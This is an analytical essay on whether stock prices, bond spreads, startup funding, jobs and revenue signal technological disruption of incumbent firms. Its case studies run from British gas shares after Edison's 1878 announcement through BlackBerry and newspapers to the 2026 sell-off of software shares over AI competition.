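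The evidence for Pástor and Veronesi's model is suggestive but not decisive. They date the economy's adoption of the internet to 2002 partly because share prices stopped falling and beta peaked then, so the same data help to set the date and to test the model. Investor overexcitement could also explain much of the rise and fall in prices, though it explains less about the timing of productivity growth.

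In the model, the valuations of old firms fall gradually from the time the technology arrives, because it adds risk to the whole economy. Yet these firms later adopt the technology and become more productive. Some economists have explained the market's fall in 1973–74 in a related way, as an early response to computers. So a fall in the share prices of established firms across many industries is poor evidence that any particular industry is losing its customers.

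The second result is that the boom and crash are visible only afterwards. In the simulations, the economy adopted about 2% of new technologies. Investors never expected a crash, because they didn't know which technologies would succeed. Anyone who studies only the railways and the internet, which both succeeded, will overestimate how often rising technology shares lead to disruption.

### What lenders and new entrants add

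Lenders provide a useful second opinion because they gain little from good news, since the most they can get is their money back with interest. Ignoring discounting, suppose a firm owes 60, due next year, and is certain to be worth 100, so its shares are worth 40. Then AI makes the firm equally likely to be worth 160 or 50. Shareholders will get either 100 or nothing, an average of 50, so the shares rise by 25%. Lenders will get either 60 or 50, an average of 55, so the debt loses 8% of its value. The shares rise and the debt falls even though both groups agree about the firm's prospects, which now include a 50% chance of failure.

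Something similar seems to have happened after ChatGPT's release, on a much smaller scale. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined American corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024, using Eisfeldt and colleagues' measure of exposed workforces. Firms with more exposed workforces, whose shares had gained, had to pay relatively more to borrow. The gap was almost 0.08 percentage points for a typical difference in exposure, and wider for firms with weaker finances. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this small increase to uncertainty about how restructuring will turn out. Even so, a rising share price doesn't rule out a growing risk of failure, so bond yields are worth checking too.

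#### Do start-ups signal trouble for older firms?

Becker and Ivashina (2022), in *Disruption and Credit Markets*, asked whether older firms default more often after investors have put a lot of money into young firms in the same industry. They used American corporate bonds from 1970 to 2019 and divided firms into 30 industries. For each industry, they measured over five years how much venture capital (money for young private firms) went in, how well those investments did, and what share of listed firms had recently joined the stock market. They then counted defaults in the following year, leaving out bonds from newly listed firms.

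All three measures were associated with more defaults, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in each measure. On average, about 1% of firms defaulted in a year.

| Measure of newcomers | Relative increase in default risk (hazard model) | Added yearly chance of default (linear model) |
|---|---|---|
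| Venture capital invested | 63% | 0.1 points |
| Returns on venture investments | 480% | 0.5 points |
| Share of firms newly listed | 126% | 0.6 points |

The 480% figure is hard to take literally because, in the linear model, strong venture returns raise the chance of default over five years from 4.9% to 7.1%, a rise of about half. Becker and Ivashina prefer the hazard model because it is better suited to rare events.

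New listings were most strongly linked to defaults two or three years after the end of the five-year window, which is a useful lead time. Diversified companies also closed or sold more of their divisions in industries with many new listings, and lenders charged risky borrowers in those industries about a third of a percentage point more. In the airline industry, for example, JetBlue started with venture capital in 1998 and went public in 2002, and several older airlines defaulted after losing passengers to it and to Southwest.

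Becker and Ivashina found that past defaults in an industry did not predict later venture funding or listings, which suggests that entrepreneurs weren't moving in because the incumbents were already weak. Founders might still foresee a decline that has not yet caused defaults, but they would have to foresee it years ahead. The link between listings and later defaults also held after controlling for the industry's valuation, so it probably doesn't just reflect young firms listing during a boom that later ends badly. Ordinary booms and slumps in demand should help or hurt old and new firms together, which would weaken the link rather than create it. Becker and Ivashina don't claim that venture funding causes defaults, only that both can follow from the same disruption.

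The link was weak or absent among the very largest firms and those with almost no debt. Many of the incumbents that AI might threaten are in one or both groups, so they could lose a lot of business without defaulting.

The base rate, or how often an event happens in comparable cases before considering any signal, also limits what the measure can show about one firm. Even at a five-year default rate of 7.1%, about 93 firms in 100 don't default. A surge of venture money should modestly raise an analyst's estimate of default risk in an industry, but it shows little about which firms will fail.

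Industry boundaries cause problems here, as they do in official statistics. Becker and Ivashina point out that Google took the advertising that had paid for local newspapers, although it was not a newspaper company. Venture databases would probably file an AI start-up that handles insurance claims under software. An analyst studying insurers should instead sort start-ups by their target customers, and check whether those customers are insurers themselves or are paying the start-up instead of an insurer. If insurers are buying the start-ups' products to cut costs, venture funding for those start-ups is not a sign that insurers are losing business.

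## Past technology shifts in which the indicators disagreed

Investors have sold shares in software companies while the industry's sales were still growing, as others did in earlier technology shifts. In those shifts, share prices, jobs and revenue turned in different orders. Investors' warnings were sometimes useful, sometimes late, and once decades early.

### British gas companies, 1878

In 1878 gas lit Britain's streets, shops and wealthier homes, and investors regarded gas shares as among the safest available. Electric light existed, but mostly as arc lamps, which were too harsh for an ordinary room. On 8 October, The Times published a letter reporting that Thomas Edison, already famous for the phonograph, had found a way to divide electric light among any number of small lamps.

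Within days, shares in many gas companies had fallen by £3 to £17, according to The Spectator, a London weekly. Gas share prices ranged from about £5 to £200, and The Spectator put the first week's falls at 5% to 10% in many cases.

The slide in gas shares lasted longer than a week. *Fall in Gas Shares* (1879), a report in New Zealand's Lyttelton Times, compares London prices in late August with those on 25 October. Stock in Imperial Continental, which supplied gas to European cities, fell from about 175 to 135, or 23%. A Gas Light and Coke Company stock with a maximum dividend of 7% fell 17%, while the company's 10% preference stock, whose holders had first claim on the profits, fell only 9%.

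Some of the fall came before The Times published the letter. *Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison*, sent by Edison's London agent on 7 October, already reported a "panic in gas shares". *Gas Versus Electricity*, an article in Nature in early 1879, dated the start of the fall to August and blamed it on British visitors who had come home from Paris impressed by the electric lamps in the Avenue de l'Opéra. Attributing the whole fall since August to Edison would therefore overstate his effect, though an analyst who looked only at the days after 8 October would miss the start of it.

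An observer that October had little evidence. Edison would not explain his method until he had secured his patents. The claim that his light would cost a twentieth as much as gas came from an excited article in the New York Sun, and The Spectator doubted it. If the claim was right, the gasworks and the skills of their staff would lose most of their value. But the gas companies had capital and experience of digging up streets, so they might end up selling electric light themselves. The Spectator thought the revolution in lighting would take at least two years.

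Even an investor who foresaw what electricity would do should not have sold at the lowest prices. The 10% preference stock cost about 202 in August, a yield of just under 5%. At a discount rate of 5%, payments more than 40 years away make up only about 14% of the value of a steady income. A fall of about 14% would therefore have been justified if electricity were going to end all income from gas after 40 years. Two of the three stocks fell further than that, and electricity eventually replaced gas only for lighting.

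*Gas Versus Electricity* reported that by early 1879 gas shares had been rising steadily for weeks. According to *Heroes of the Telegraph*, they later recovered their old value because electric light was slow to appear.

Edison's second announcement, around New Year 1880, came with much better evidence. A Times correspondent staying in Edison's house described lamps made of a strip of carbonised cardboard in a glass globe nearly empty of air. They cost a shilling each, users could turn them up or down like gas, and some had burned for ten days. Yet *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, an article in The Spectator, reported that gas shares fell by only 5% to 10%. The magazine thought that shareholders had learned from the first panic and were waiting to see the lamps for themselves. The size of a price reaction is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because it also depends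 on how recently investors were fooled.

#### Thirty-five more years of growth

*The London Gasworks* (Matthews, 1981) reports that London's gas companies made 17.5 billion cubic feet of gas in 1878 and 47.4 billion in 1913. National gas output tripled between 1882 and 1914. Matthews concludes that electricity did not hold back the growth in demand for gas before the First World War.

Several figures could have been mistaken for signs of disruption. Growth in London's gas output slowed from 7.0% a year in the 1870s to 1.9% in the 1900s. Matthews thinks electricity explains some of the later slowdown, but more efficient gas appliances explain more of it. The most important of these appliances was the incandescent mantle, a gauze that glowed in the flame. It spread during the 1890s and gave at least four times as much light as a simple open flame from the same amount of gas. Sales per customer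 also fell, from about 89,000 cubic feet in 1890 to 33,000 in 1914, mainly because companies had signed up working-class homes by installing coin-operated meters, and the number of customers had quadrupled.

Falling profits were a misleading sign of disruption for London's three gas companies. They earned 43% less in 1890 than in 1888, just as electricity companies were winning customers in the West End. But higher coal prices caused most of the drop, and higher wages about a quarter. By 1892 most of the lost profit had returned.

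The clearest early evidence of a real loss came from one wealthy district. The Open University's *It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting* reprints a newspaper account of a Gas Light and Coke Company shareholders' meeting. The company's revenue around Bond Street, which the chairman said had more electric lighting than anywhere in the world, had fallen from £77,679 in 1889 to £73,538 in 1891. Its total revenue had risen by £92,000 in the last year, although a price rise probably accounted for part of that. The chairman concluded that electric light was a luxury for people who didn't much care what it cost, which remained true for a generation. The Bond Street figures showed that rich customers were moving to electricity, but gave no indication of how long everyone else would take to follow.

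In 1900 electricity was still comparatively unimportant for lighting homes anywhere, according to Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900*. The main shift to electricity in London homes came in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the London Museum's *When did London get electricity?*, and gas companies kept much of the street lighting until the 1930s. By then they had found other uses for gas. In 1914 the three London gas companies were renting out more than a million stoves, and by 1939 cooking took three-quarters of the gas that British homes used.

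Investors who bought British electrical shares in the early 1880s did worse than those who kept their gas shares. British electrical companies raised about £2.2 million from the public in 1882, and their shares collapsed by the end of the year. *Shorting the Future?* (2020) attributes the collapse to self-serving decisions by the managers of the most prominent electrical firm, and finds that competition from gas had no perceptible effect on the electrical industry's launch. In June 1883, the Gas Light and Coke Company was the most valuable company on the London market outside railways and banking.

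### American incumbents, 1973–1974

The claim that investors foresaw a technology shift is much harder to check for the American crash of 1973–74, because they would have had to foresee it more than ten years ahead. The total value of the US stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for a decade, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000). The price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 in December 1972 to 7.5 two years later. The index fell by only a little over 40%, so companies' earnings were still rising, helped by inflation.

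Jovanovic, who developed the argument with Jeremy Greenwood and Bart Hobijn, proposes that investors were reacting to the microprocessor. Intel had produced its second one by late 1972, and within two years a capable programmer could buy an affordable personal computer, so investors should have been able to see that computing would soon be cheap. On this account, they also expected large established companies to adopt it badly, because their equipment, staff and managers suited the old methods. Those companies' shares fell at once. The companies that would gain were still private or did not yet exist, so no rise in their share prices offset the fall. The market recovered when they joined it in the 1980s, as Microsoft did in 1986.

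Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, set out the full version of the theory. Jovanovic summarises the evidence for it:

- Shares fell furthest in the sectors that used information technology most, and shares in services did worse than those of many manufacturers.
- Companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.
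- Shares in small companies, which were presumably less set in their ways, beat the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982.
- Households kept spending even though their shares had lost value, as they would if they expected higher incomes later.

The oil shock of late 1973 is the obvious rival explanation for the fall in market value. Jovanovic argues that more expensive oil should have hurt current earnings more than distant ones, so the value of the market should have risen relative to GDP. Oil was also a small part of most companies' costs, and shares in sectors that used a lot of it fell no further than others. These are reasonable objections to the idea that oil bills reduced profits directly, but they are weaker against the idea that expensive energy made existing machines obsolete. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva's model of that second effect accounts for more than half of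 the fall without any role for computers.

#### Testing the theory against the economy

Tobin's q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings, equipment and inventories, halved in 1973–74 and did not recover until the 1990s. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, asked whether attributing this pattern to computers fits what happened to investment, consumption and output.

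He built a model economy with two kinds of equipment, old and new, in which firms can't convert one kind into the other. In the model, old equipment is worth less than its replacement cost only when firms have too much of it and stop buying more. He then ran the model under three scenarios.

In one version, people learn in 1974 that a better technology will arrive later. In the model this has no effect on q, because firms still need old equipment in the meantime and keep buying some. The news could have lowered q for a decade only if firms had bought none. The stock of equipment and buildings would then have shrunk by 5% a year, but it grew by 27%.

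In another version of the model, the better technology arrives in 1974. Peralta-Alva could match the fall in q by making the new technology 50% more productive than the old one. But firms in the model then buy so much new equipment that investment rises by 57% relative to output, whereas the actual economy stagnated.

The version of the model that fits best combines the arrival of computers with an unexpected slowdown in the productivity of old methods, which did occur. It reproduces the path of output and investment fairly well, but it lowers Tobin's q by only 20%, about two-fifths of the actual fall, and q then recovers too quickly. Computers may have been one cause of the crash, but this result is evidence against the claim that foresight about them explains most of it.

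The model assumes perfect competition, so its incumbents have no excess profits for newcomers to take. Peralta-Alva therefore looked in company data for signs that incumbents had lost profits to newcomers. If newcomers had been taking business from incumbents, industries should have become less concentrated, but between 1974 and 1984 concentration, if anything, rose. The market value of the older companies, relative to their sales, began to recover around 1986. Their profit margins did not fall when newcomers' margins rose. This is more direct evidence about disruption than share prices, and it suggests that incumbents as a group did not lose their business to newcomers in those years, though incumbents in some industries may have.

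Jovanovic gives one figure that suggests the opposite. Companies listed before 1935 lost about 2.2% of their share of the stock market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. Their share would halve in 31 years at the earlier rate and in 20 at the later one. But their share also shrinks whenever new companies list, even if the old ones lose no customers.

An observer at the end of 1974 could not have used the crash to pick out threatened industries. Share values in every broad industry that Peralta-Alva examined had fallen by at least 30% since 1972. The country was in a recession, inflation was high and oil had quadrupled in price. Greenwood and Jovanovic did not publish the computer explanation until 1999.

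### American newspapers

Newspaper share prices were a better warning. US newspaper companies began to lose market value in about 2004. Gannett, the largest, reached its highest share price, about $91, in the spring of that year. Listed newspaper companies lost 42% of their value between the start of 2005 and the end of 2007, according to the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a research group. The S&P 500 rose by about 21% over the same period, so newspaper shares roughly halved relative to the market. Because this fall came before the financial crisis, it is much stronger evidence of disruption than the 83% they lost in 2008.

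Advertising was newspapers' main source of income. The Newspaper Association of America, the publishers' trade body, put total advertising revenue, including from websites, at $48.7 billion in 2000 and a record $49.4 billion in 2005. It fell to $27.6 billion in 2009. On these figures, share prices led revenue by about a year.

Gannett's shares peaked before advertising revenue did, but this lead disappears after adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 13% between 2000 and 2005, so the record revenue of 2005 was worth roughly a tenth less than that of 2000. After inflation, advertising revenue peaked four years before the shares did.

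The total also hid a shift between kinds of advertising. Newspapers' revenue from job adverts fell from $8.7 billion in 2000 to about $5 billion in 2006, as employers began to advertise online. Over the same period, a housing boom raised revenue from property adverts from about $3 billion to about $5 billion. An observer in 2005 who looked at each category could have seen that newspapers had not won back the job adverts they lost in the 2001 recession, although the economy had recovered. That was good evidence that the internet, not the recession, was responsible. When the housing boom ended, property adverts no longer offset the loss.

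Weekday newspaper circulation began falling much earlier, from a peak of about 63 million in 1984 to about 56 million by 2000. Television and changing habits caused most of that decline, since few people read news online before the late 1990s. An analyst who had treated it as a signal of disruption by the internet would have predicted the disruption correctly, but only by coincidence.

Total newspaper employment started falling long before newsroom employment did. Newspapers employed about 458,000 people in 1990, and the number then fell for more than 25 years, partly because computers had replaced typesetters and other production staff. The production cuts reduced costs and helped profits, so they were not a sign of disruption. The American Society of News Editors counted about 56,000 newsroom staff in 2001, 55,000 in 2007 and 41,500 in 2010. Most of the loss came after advertising revenue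 had started to fall, so newsroom employment was a lagging indicator.

Professional investors and publishers disagreed about what the falling share prices meant. In November 2005 the largest shareholder in Knight Ridder, the second-largest newspaper company, pressed it to sell itself. The following March, McClatchy, another newspaper company, agreed to buy it for about $4.5 billion and take on $2 billion of its debt. McClatchy's managers knew the industry well, but they bought near the peak of the advertising market. McClatchy filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

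### BlackBerry

Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, is a clear case of a company whose share price fell long before its revenue. Its shares reached their highest closing price, about $147, in June 2008. Annual revenue peaked about two years and eight months later, at $19.9 billion in the financial year that ended in February 2011. Quarterly revenue was highest in the last quarter of that year. Annual revenue fell to $18.4 billion the next year and $11.1 billion the year after.

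The financial crisis is a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in RIM's share price. By early December 2008 RIM's shares had lost more than 70%, but the S&P 500 had also lost about a third, and shares in fast-growing companies usually fall further than the market. By September 2009 RIM's shares had recovered to above $80, and an observer could reasonably have called the fall a false alarm.

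Comparing June 2008 with February 2011 removes most of the effect of the crisis. The S&P 500 was at almost exactly the same level in both months, but in February 2011 RIM's shares were at about $70, less than half their peak. The company's yearly earnings had meanwhile risen from $2.26 to $6.34 a share, so its earnings multiple had dropped from about 65 to 11. The multiple would have come down even if RIM had faced no new competitor, because at 65 investors were expecting extraordinary growth. But a multiple of 11, after earnings had almost tripled in three years, meant that they expected the growth to stop or reverse.

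Fast sales growth in other countries hid RIM's decline in America, where its revenue fell from $8.6 billion to $7.8 billion in a year when its total revenue rose by a third. Americans were among the first to buy iPhones and Android phones, so their choices were the better guide to what would happen elsewhere, as the choices of gas customers in Bond Street had been. But RIM's sales in other countries followed within about a year, while the rest of London took about three decades to follow Bond Street.

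Investors were also slower to react than the lead of two years and eight months suggests. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and RIM's share price more than doubled over the following year. Anyone who sold on the day the iPhone came out would have missed that rise, but would still have done better than someone who held the shares until the end of 2011, when they cost about $15.

RIM's hiring gave no early warning. The company kept adding staff until 2011 and announced 2,000 job cuts that July, about five months after its best quarter ended. Its managers apparently trusted its sales figures. Hiring is a leading indicator only when managers see the threat before their customers act on it.

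### Telephone directories

Two American publishers of printed telephone directories, Idearc and R.H. Donnelley, went bankrupt in 2009. The small businesses that paid them for adverts in the yellow pages were beginning to find customers through search engines instead.

The telephone company Verizon spun off its directory business as Idearc, a separate listed company, in November 2006. Idearc's revenue was already falling, from about $3.4 billion in 2005 to $3.2 billion in 2006, but its shares rose to more than $35 by mid-2007. They had fallen below $18 by the end of that year and to pennies by the end of 2008. Idearc filed for bankruptcy on 31 March 2009.

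R.H. Donnelley followed a similar path. Its shares reached about $80 in mid-2007, ended the year at about $36, and were nearly worthless when it filed for bankruptcy on 28 May 2009. Its revenue is a less useful guide because buying a large rival, Dex Media, in January 2006 had raised its reported sales. Those sales then fell from about $2.7 billion to $2.6 billion in 2008.

Share prices therefore fell a little under two years before the bankruptcies, but after the business had begun to decline. Idearc's revenue turned down before its share price, the reverse of what happened at RIM. Customers signed up for a year at a time and saw the results of their adverts in the number of calls they received, so revenue could respond fairly quickly.

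Debt explains why the shares collapsed so completely. Idearc owed about $9 billion when it left Verizon. At $36 a share, its roughly 146 million shares were worth a little over $5 billion, so the whole business was worth about $14 billion. Losing a little over a third of that value was enough to leave shareholders with nothing. If lenders still expected their money back, a loss of only about a fifth was enough to bring the shares below $18 at the end of 2007. The collapse in the share price made the business seem to be declining faster than it was.

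Debt also makes the bankruptcies a poor way to date the disruption. Idearc still made a profit in 2008, but it could not carry its debt as revenue shrank and credit markets froze. With less debt, it would probably have survived 2009 as a smaller company. But the loss of business outlasted both the crisis and the debt. Idearc left bankruptcy as SuperMedia, whose revenue in 2012 was less than half of Idearc's in 2008. SuperMedia merged with the successor to R.H. Donnelley in 2013, and the combined company went bankrupt again in 2016.

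Lenders misjudged the directory business as shareholders did, and in late 2006 they were willing to lend Idearc billions of dollars even though its sales were falling. The telephone companies had judged it better. Qwest, Sprint, SBC and Verizon all sold or separated some or all of their directory operations between 2002 and 2006. Observers could have noticed that the firms with the longest experience of directories were leaving. But the signal was ambiguous, because those firms had other reasons to sell, including their own debts, and the buyers were professional investors with access to the same accounts.

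### The dates side by side

| Case | Share prices turned | Jobs turned | Revenue or output turned | What share prices signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gas companies | August–October 1878, recovering by early 1879 | Not known | London output grew until 1913; homes switched to electric light mainly in the 1920s and 1930s | False alarm for decades |
| US incumbents | 1973–74 | Not known for these firms | No general loss of business to newcomers by 1984 | Unclear |
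| US newspapers | About 2004 | Newsrooms: after 2007 | 2005, or 2000 after inflation | One year early, or four years late |
| BlackBerry (RIM) | June 2008 | July 2011 | December 2010–February 2011; a year earlier in the US | Nearly three years early |
| Idearc | Mid-2007 | Not known | Already falling in 2006 | At least a year late |
| R.H. Donnelley | Mid-2007 | Not known | 2008, though a purchase clouds the figures | About a year early |

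As with Moore's recession indicators, the usable warnings were shorter than the table implies, because nobody could know in September 2009 that RIM's share price would never return to $147.

### What cases chosen with hindsight leave out

These five cases are memorable because something dramatic happened in each. They show that share prices may lead revenue by years or follow it, but not how often prices fell and nothing followed.

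Suppose that over ten years, share prices in 25 of 100 industries fall by 30% relative to the market. New technology disrupts five of these industries, and the other 20 recover. It also disrupts two industries without such a fall beforehand. A historian who studies the seven disrupted industries finds that a large fall came before five of the disruptions, or 71%. An investor who acts on every large fall is right in only five cases out of 25, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but a collection of famous disruptions gives only the historian's figure, because it leaves out the industries that recovered.

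Shares in RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, fell by more than 90% between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom, but the company's annual revenue then grew from about $300 million to almost $20 billion. Accounts of BlackBerry's later decline seldom mention this false alarm because it does not fit the story. The crash of 1973–74 would also count as a false alarm for most of the industries it hit.

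Share price falls caused by inventions that later failed also leave fewer records. Historians remember the gas panic because Edison later became the symbol of electric light. If he had failed, the only record of it would be in old price lists, as with most panics about inventions that did not work.

The recent cases of newspapers, BlackBerry and the directory publishers are not fully independent. All three went through the 2008 financial crisis, and newspapers and directories lost advertisers to some of the same internet companies. They therefore provide less evidence about share prices in general than three shifts in different decades would.

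For a fair test, an analyst would list all industries as of a fixed date, including those that now seem dull. The analyst would then apply one rule, set in advance, to all of them and count every outcome. Becker and Ivashina's study of bond defaults came close because it covered 30 industries over half a century.

The time limit would strongly affect the count. With a five-year limit, the 1878 gas panic counts as a false alarm and the fall in RIM's shares as a correct warning. With a 60-year limit, the gas panic also counts as a correct warning about lighting, but one of little use to a shareholder who sold in October 1878 and missed decades of dividends.

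## AI cases since 2023: software, Chegg and Teleperformance

Since 2023, investors have sold off shares at least three times because they feared that customers would switch to AI. They sold shares in the homework-help company Chegg in May 2023, the call-centre company Teleperformance in February 2024, and most large software companies in early 2026. Chegg has since lost most of its revenue. The other companies' results still have more than one possible explanation.

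### Software shares in 2026

#### The fall from January to April

Most business software companies sell subscriptions, and many charge for each employee who uses the product. AI could hurt them if customers use AI coding tools to build their own software instead, or employ fewer people and so need fewer subscriptions.

Both fears grew in late January 2026. SAP, Europe's largest software company, gave a weak outlook, and AI companies released several new products close together. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork for office tasks, Anthropic's plug-ins for legal work, and OpenAI's Frontier for building and managing AI agents. By 6 February an index of North American software shares had lost more than 20% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 was flat, so a general fall in the market was not the cause.

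The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its April low, according to Jose (2026) in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Investors called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS), which means software sold by subscription.

Software companies also had older problems. Struta reports that their growth fell from about 30% a year in 2021–22 to a low in early 2025, then levelled off. Corporate IT departments were spending new money on AI instead of extra software features. Since 2019, software companies had also more than doubled the shares they gave employees as pay, which reduced other shareholders' stakes. Investors knew all this before January, so these problems better explain why they were ready to sell than why they sold in those particular weeks.

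#### A study of 31 firms

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* looked at three dates in early 2026, when the news mostly concerned the use of AI to update old computer systems, including programs in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still rely on. The study covered eight firms that service such systems, including IBM and Accenture, and sixteen financial firms that depend on them. It compared their returns with those of seven large software and technology firms.

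| Date | News | Average return of service firms | Average return of financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Anthropic event on AI coding for IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February | Reaction to Anthropic's work on COBOL | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Each figure covers three days, from the day before the date to the day after, and excludes the movement predicted from the seven comparison firms. The near-zero return for service firms and the worse return for financial firms are for 5 March, not 24 February.

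About 5.5 points of the service firms' 6.4% fall came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the news. They lost only 0.9% over the two days starting 24 February, so an analyst who took 24 February as the first day would have missed most of the reaction.

The study can't show how far software shares fell, because Salesforce and ServiceNow were among its seven comparison firms. If the same news lowered their share prices, the study understates the service firms' losses.

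One of the study's predictions also failed. Cheaper modernisation should help the banks and insurers that have to pay for it, but their shares did worse than those of the comparison firms on all three dates. Investors may have expected the changeover to be expensive, or bank shares may have fallen for unrelated reasons.

The study calls itself exploratory and its sample small. In a regression for February that controlled for how often each firm's filings mentioned old systems, service firms did 2.6 points worse, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. IBM, one of eight firms in the group, had its steepest one-day fall since 2000 that week, so IBM alone could account for much of the average.

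#### What sales and hiring showed

The companies' sales were still growing when the shares fell. ServiceNow's contracted revenue was growing by about 20% a year. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking projects, increased its revenue by 23% in the last quarter of 2025, and its net revenue retention for online products was above 120%. In February, Paul Wick, chief investment officer of the fund manager Seligman Investments, told Struta there was no real sign that companies had replaced large software suppliers with tools they had built using AI.

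One would expect that in February whether or not the fear was justified, since most customers were still under contract. If ServiceNow's three-year contracts expire at an even rate, about 28% of those in force at the end of January 2026 had come up for renewal by the end of November. Its 98% renewal rate may also not reflect customers who renewed for fewer users.

Hiring changed, but the change is hard to read as a sign of lost customers. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 by September 2025, according to its chief executive, Marc Benioff, who said AI was handling much of the work. In March 2026 Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and said it would use the savings to invest in AI and in sales to large companies. Both cuts could raise profits. Cutting sales staff in response to fewer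 orders would be a worse sign.

Wick also pointed out that job cuts at large companies reduce the number of software subscriptions they need. An analyst following Salesforce should therefore watch its customers' hiring as well as its own. If banks and insurers employ fewer office workers, Salesforce could lose revenue at the next renewal even if it keeps every customer.

#### The recovery

Software shares began to recover in late June. According to Jose, the software and services index rose more between July and September than in any quarter since 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

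Higher earnings forecasts explain only a small part of the rise. With the index set to 100 in late January, it was at 74 in April and above 100 by October. Raising forecast growth from 13.8% to 20.6% raises forecast 2026 earnings by about 6%, which would lift the index only from 74 to 78. The rest of the recovery came from a higher earnings multiple, so investors had mainly changed their minds about the years after 2026 or about the risk of owning software shares.

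Falling interest rates are unlikely to explain the rise in Atlassian and Salesforce shares. Both rose about 3% on 23 September, the same day long-term US government bond yields hit their highest level in nearly two decades (Moadel, 2026, *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides*). Higher yields normally push software shares down.

The index also recovered without some of its best-known members:

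| Company | Main product | Share price since the start of 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Login and identity security | +98% | 5 November |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +86% | 5 November |
| Palantir | Data and AI platforms | −13% | 5 November |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer service software | about −20% | Late August |
| ServiceNow | IT support and workflow software | almost −43% | 22 November |

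The first three figures come from Moadel (2026), *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, and include a sharp fall that day. The Salesforce figure is from Henriques (2026), *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, and the ServiceNow figure is from *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment website.

A few large gains can hide many losses in an index. This index was up 5% for the year on 6 October. If security companies had made up a tenth of it and doubled in value, it could have gained that much even if the other 90% had lost about 6%. The one-tenth weight is only an illustration, but cybersecurity firms did lead the recovery, and CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled by that date.

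Investors' fear in early 2026 that AI would hurt security companies also now looks mistaken, since AI seems to have increased demand for their products. Jonathan Ho, an analyst at William Blair, told MarketWatch in *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) that opinion had shifted during the year from seeing security firms as threatened by AI to seeing their products as essential for using it. One reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model made companies more worried about attacks.

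#### November and December

Software shares fell again in the autumn, but this had little to do with AI replacing software. *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on 16 October ServiceNow and Palantir fell 5% and Salesforce 4% because investors were unsure who would pay for the AI industry's data centres.

A larger fall followed the US midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates from both parties attacked AI data centres, and investors sold shares connected with the AI boom. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost more than 5% during the day. Palantir fell 10%, although its quarterly revenue had just grown 96%. Okta also fell 10% and CrowdStrike 9%, but software companies whose shares had already dropped on fears of AI competition barely moved, Moadel reports.

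Investors sold software shares in January because they expected AI to advance quickly, and in early November because they feared that spending on AI would slow. A software index fell both times, but the episodes are easier to tell apart by how companies within the sector performed. In November, the year's biggest winners did worst.

Two weeks later the older worry seemed to return. Salesforce shares fell 9.5% in one day and 16% in a week. Shares in Workday, which sells HR and finance software, also fell. *Salesforce Aktie* asked in its headline whether the software industry was becoming a victim of AI.

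Salesforce then reported that its revenue for August to October rose 13% to $11.63 billion, beating analysts' forecasts, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. But the company forecast revenue growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter. It also forecast 9% growth in contracted revenue due within twelve months, below the 11% analysts had expected. The shares fell more than 10% after hours. Before trading began on 4 December, they were at $181.52, roughly 30% below their price at the start of the year, according to *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026).

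Salesforce's purchase of Informatica probably explains most of the forecast drop in growth from 13% to between 8% and 10%. Salesforce bought Informatica, a data-management company with sales of about $1.6 billion a year, in November 2025. Informatica added about four percentage points to Salesforce's growth in the quarter to October, because the same quarter of 2025 did not include its sales. The next quarter will be compared with one that includes most of those sales, so the extra growth disappears. Without Informatica, Salesforce was growing at around 9% before the forecast, and it expected to keep growing at about that rate.

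Analysts already knew about Informatica when they predicted more revenue than Salesforce forecast. The midpoint of the forecast was only about 1% below their prediction, so the fall of more than 10% in the share price mostly reflects doubts about later years. Benioff said Salesforce had lengthened contracts across all segments. Customers who sign for longer may trust the product more, or they may have received a discount. Longer contracts will also delay the first evidence of customers leaving.

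#### Was the fear mistaken or early?

Those who think the fear was mistaken argue that AI helps the established software companies. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the broker LPL Financial, told Jose that AI had helped many of them more than it had disrupted them. Henriques and his two co-authors argue that an AI agent that closes a sale still has to look up the customer, record the conversation and store the contract, and that Salesforce already holds that data for many large companies. If several AI companies offer models of similar quality, they argue, the data will be scarcer than the models, and whoever holds it can charge more.

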